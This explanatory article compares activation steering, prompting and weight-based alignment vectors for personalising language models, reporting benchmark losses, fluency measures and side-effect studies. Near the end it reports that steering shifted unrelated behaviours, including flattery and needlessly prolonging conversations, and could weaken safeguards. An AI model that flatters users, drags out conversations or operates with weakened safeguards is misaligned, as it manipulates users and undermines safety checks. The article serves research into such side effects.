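Bo and colleagues like the bottom-left answer. They imagine a person with little money who asks for a treat and gets something affordable. But someone who wanted a luxury tent would conclude that the chatbot had ignored the request. A stored preference can be out of date or wrong for the occasion, and a fixed steering strength doesn't adjust for that.

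### Practical advantages of each

A vector takes up no space in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. For a short preference, this saves very little. When Gao and colleagues added their preference prompt to Vicuna, the model slowed from 46 to 45.8 tokens a second and used 96 megabytes more memory. The saving matters more when the vector replaces a long text, such as a collection of someone's past writing.

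A better argument for steering is that its strength can be adjusted continuously. A prompt can ask for "slightly more formal" answers, but the size of the change depends on how the model interprets the phrase, and there's no reliable way to ask for a tenth more. With steering, users can set the strength with a slider, which suits people who recognise what they like but struggle to describe it. Software can also add the vector at every token, so the effect doesn't depend on the model following an instruction from much earlier in the conversation.

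Unlike steering, prompting needs no access to the model's internals, no contrast texts and no search for a layer. Anyone can read a prompt and correct it, while a confound in a steering vector may go unnoticed for a long time.

Bo and colleagues mention privacy as another advantage, since a shared "budget" vector and one number contain nothing that identifies a person. That argument is weaker for vectors built from one user's texts.

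Alignment vectors also have an adjustable strength, but they change weights instead of activations. Someone subtracts a model's weights before preference training from its weights afterwards, then adds a multiple of the difference:

W′ = W_before + λ (W_after − W_before)

A λ of 1 gives the trained model, and 0.5 goes halfway from the original weights. Generating text then takes no extra computation. But somebody has to train the model first, and the difference between the trained and original weights takes as much storage as the model. For 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for a steering vector of 4,096 numbers. A steering vector can have a different strength in every conversation, but changing λ means rewriting the weights, so one running copy of the model can't easily give different users different strengths.

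### Measuring fluency

Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, is a cheap check on fluency. Bo and colleagues combine it with the effect of steering:

normalised effect = (effect with steering − effect without) / (perplexity with steering / perplexity without)

If steering raises the preference score by 0.08 but doubles the perplexity, the normalised effect is 0.04. This measure was used to find each model's usable range of strengths. But perplexity is an imperfect measure of damage. A model that repeats one phrase forever can get a good score because it is very predictable, and slang can get a bad score even when the user asked for it. It is still necessary to read some of the answers or have a judge rate them.

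### Linear Alignment's benchmark losses

Fluent answers can still be wrong, so knowledge and reasoning need separate tests with known answers. Gao and colleagues ran Linear Alignment on 11 such benchmarks, using their prompt for helpful and harmless behaviour. The table shows six of them.

| Benchmark | Vicuna, unsteered | Vicuna, steered | Mistral, unsteered | Mistral, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
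| SQuAD 2.0 (answers from a passage) | 22.8 | 17.46 | 51.09 | 41.72 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.63 | 18.75 | 13.93 | 17.37 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 7.32 | 14.63 | 28.05 | 25 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 31.34 | 33.37 | 20.62 | 19.61 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 24.11 | 23.82 | 43.37 | 42.76 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.96 | 50.95 | 55.4 | 54.31 |

Scores changed more in tests where the model writes its answer than in tests that compare the probabilities of given options. In the five writing tests, they changed by an average of 3.8 points in Vicuna and 3.5 in Mistral, ignoring the sign. In the six probability tests, which include MMLU, the averages were 0.4 and 1.1. The two SQuAD 2.0 results are the largest losses in the comparison. This is the opposite of what Gao and colleagues report, which is that the main changes occurred in the probability tests and that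 the writing tests were not affected. They conclude that performance stayed roughly the same.

The gains also warrant some caution because HumanEval has only 164 problems. Vicuna doubled its score by solving 24 instead of 12, while Mistral solved five fewer than before.

Training did similar damage. On SQuAD 2.0, Mistral fell to 36.76 after DPO and 43.7 after PPO, and Linear Alignment scored between the two. With Vicuna, Linear Alignment scored lower than both. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a model pushed towards helpfulness might answer them anyway. Gao and colleagues didn't test the preference prompt alone, so it's unclear whether the prompt or its amplification caused Linear Alignment's losses.

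### Side effects of 23 methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. It uses AxBench's 500 concepts but with new contrast pairs, in which the same model writes both texts in answer to the same request. It also tests English-trained vectors on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

The next table shows some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. Each number is the change from the unsteered model's score in the same language, on a scale from 0 to 2. Each cell gives the result for English, then the average for the other four languages.

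| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Same prompt template for all concepts | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
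| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Some loss of relevance is expected, because an answer about cooking that keeps returning to a bridge is less relevant to cooking. But this doesn't fully explain the damage from the difference of means, which had a third of the prompt's effect and more than twice the prompt's loss of relevance. It also caused a clear loss of fluency, which the prompt didn't. In the other languages, its effect was unchanged but both losses more than doubled, which a test that checked only for the concept would have missed.

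Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects into one score. The measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and safety. They divided the amount each measure worsened by the length of its scale, then took the plain average. A-PSR scored 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger, which means the measures worsened on average by 11% and 12% of their range.

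No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt without also causing more side effects. A-PSR had a stronger effect than the prompt, and some users may accept its greater side effects to get it. The prompt had only one strength, so it couldn't reach that level. Methods that only average or compare activations generally had worse side effects than trained ones.

The single number doesn't show how the damage is spread across the measures. A score of 0.11 could mean a loss of 11 points on every measure, or a loss of 60 points on two and none on the rest. The score also treats a point of fluency as equal to a point of maths, so the maths score is more useful to someone who uses a model for maths.

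A simple trained vector called SSV had an overall score of 0.001 in AxBench at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Yang and colleagues' version raised concept expression by 0.71 points at the same layer. The benchmarks used different data and settings, so a method's very low score in one of them may reflect how the researchers set it up.

### Changes in unrelated behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for changes in behaviours that nobody had tried to steer. They applied five methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with refusal, hallucination and bias as targets, and used 18 datasets to measure the target and everything else. Their measure of side effects, called entanglement, is

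entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in all other datasets)

Changes of 2, −2 and 10 points give an entanglement of 6. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes improvements count as side effects.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement always below 2%. Social behaviours and moral or political judgements changed most, by more than 10% in Llama and about 5% in the other two models. The social behaviours included flattery, favouring certain brands and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. The worst single drop was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted political views, by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. A developer who tested only knowledge and reasoning would have missed these changes. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, so developers should repeat their safety tests with the vector in place.

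The good result for reasoning probably depends on gentle steering. Before testing, Siu and colleagues discarded every layer and strength that changed the next-token probabilities on ordinary requests by more than a KL divergence of 0.1. Without this filter, steering against hallucination and refusal became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. The filter needs no judge model or benchmark, so it is easy to add to any search for a steering strength.

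Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to affect. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective setting and added few side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary requests that the software often steered on those too. A preference like "formal" applies to nearly every request, so selecting prompts this way would do little to limit the side effects of steering toward it.
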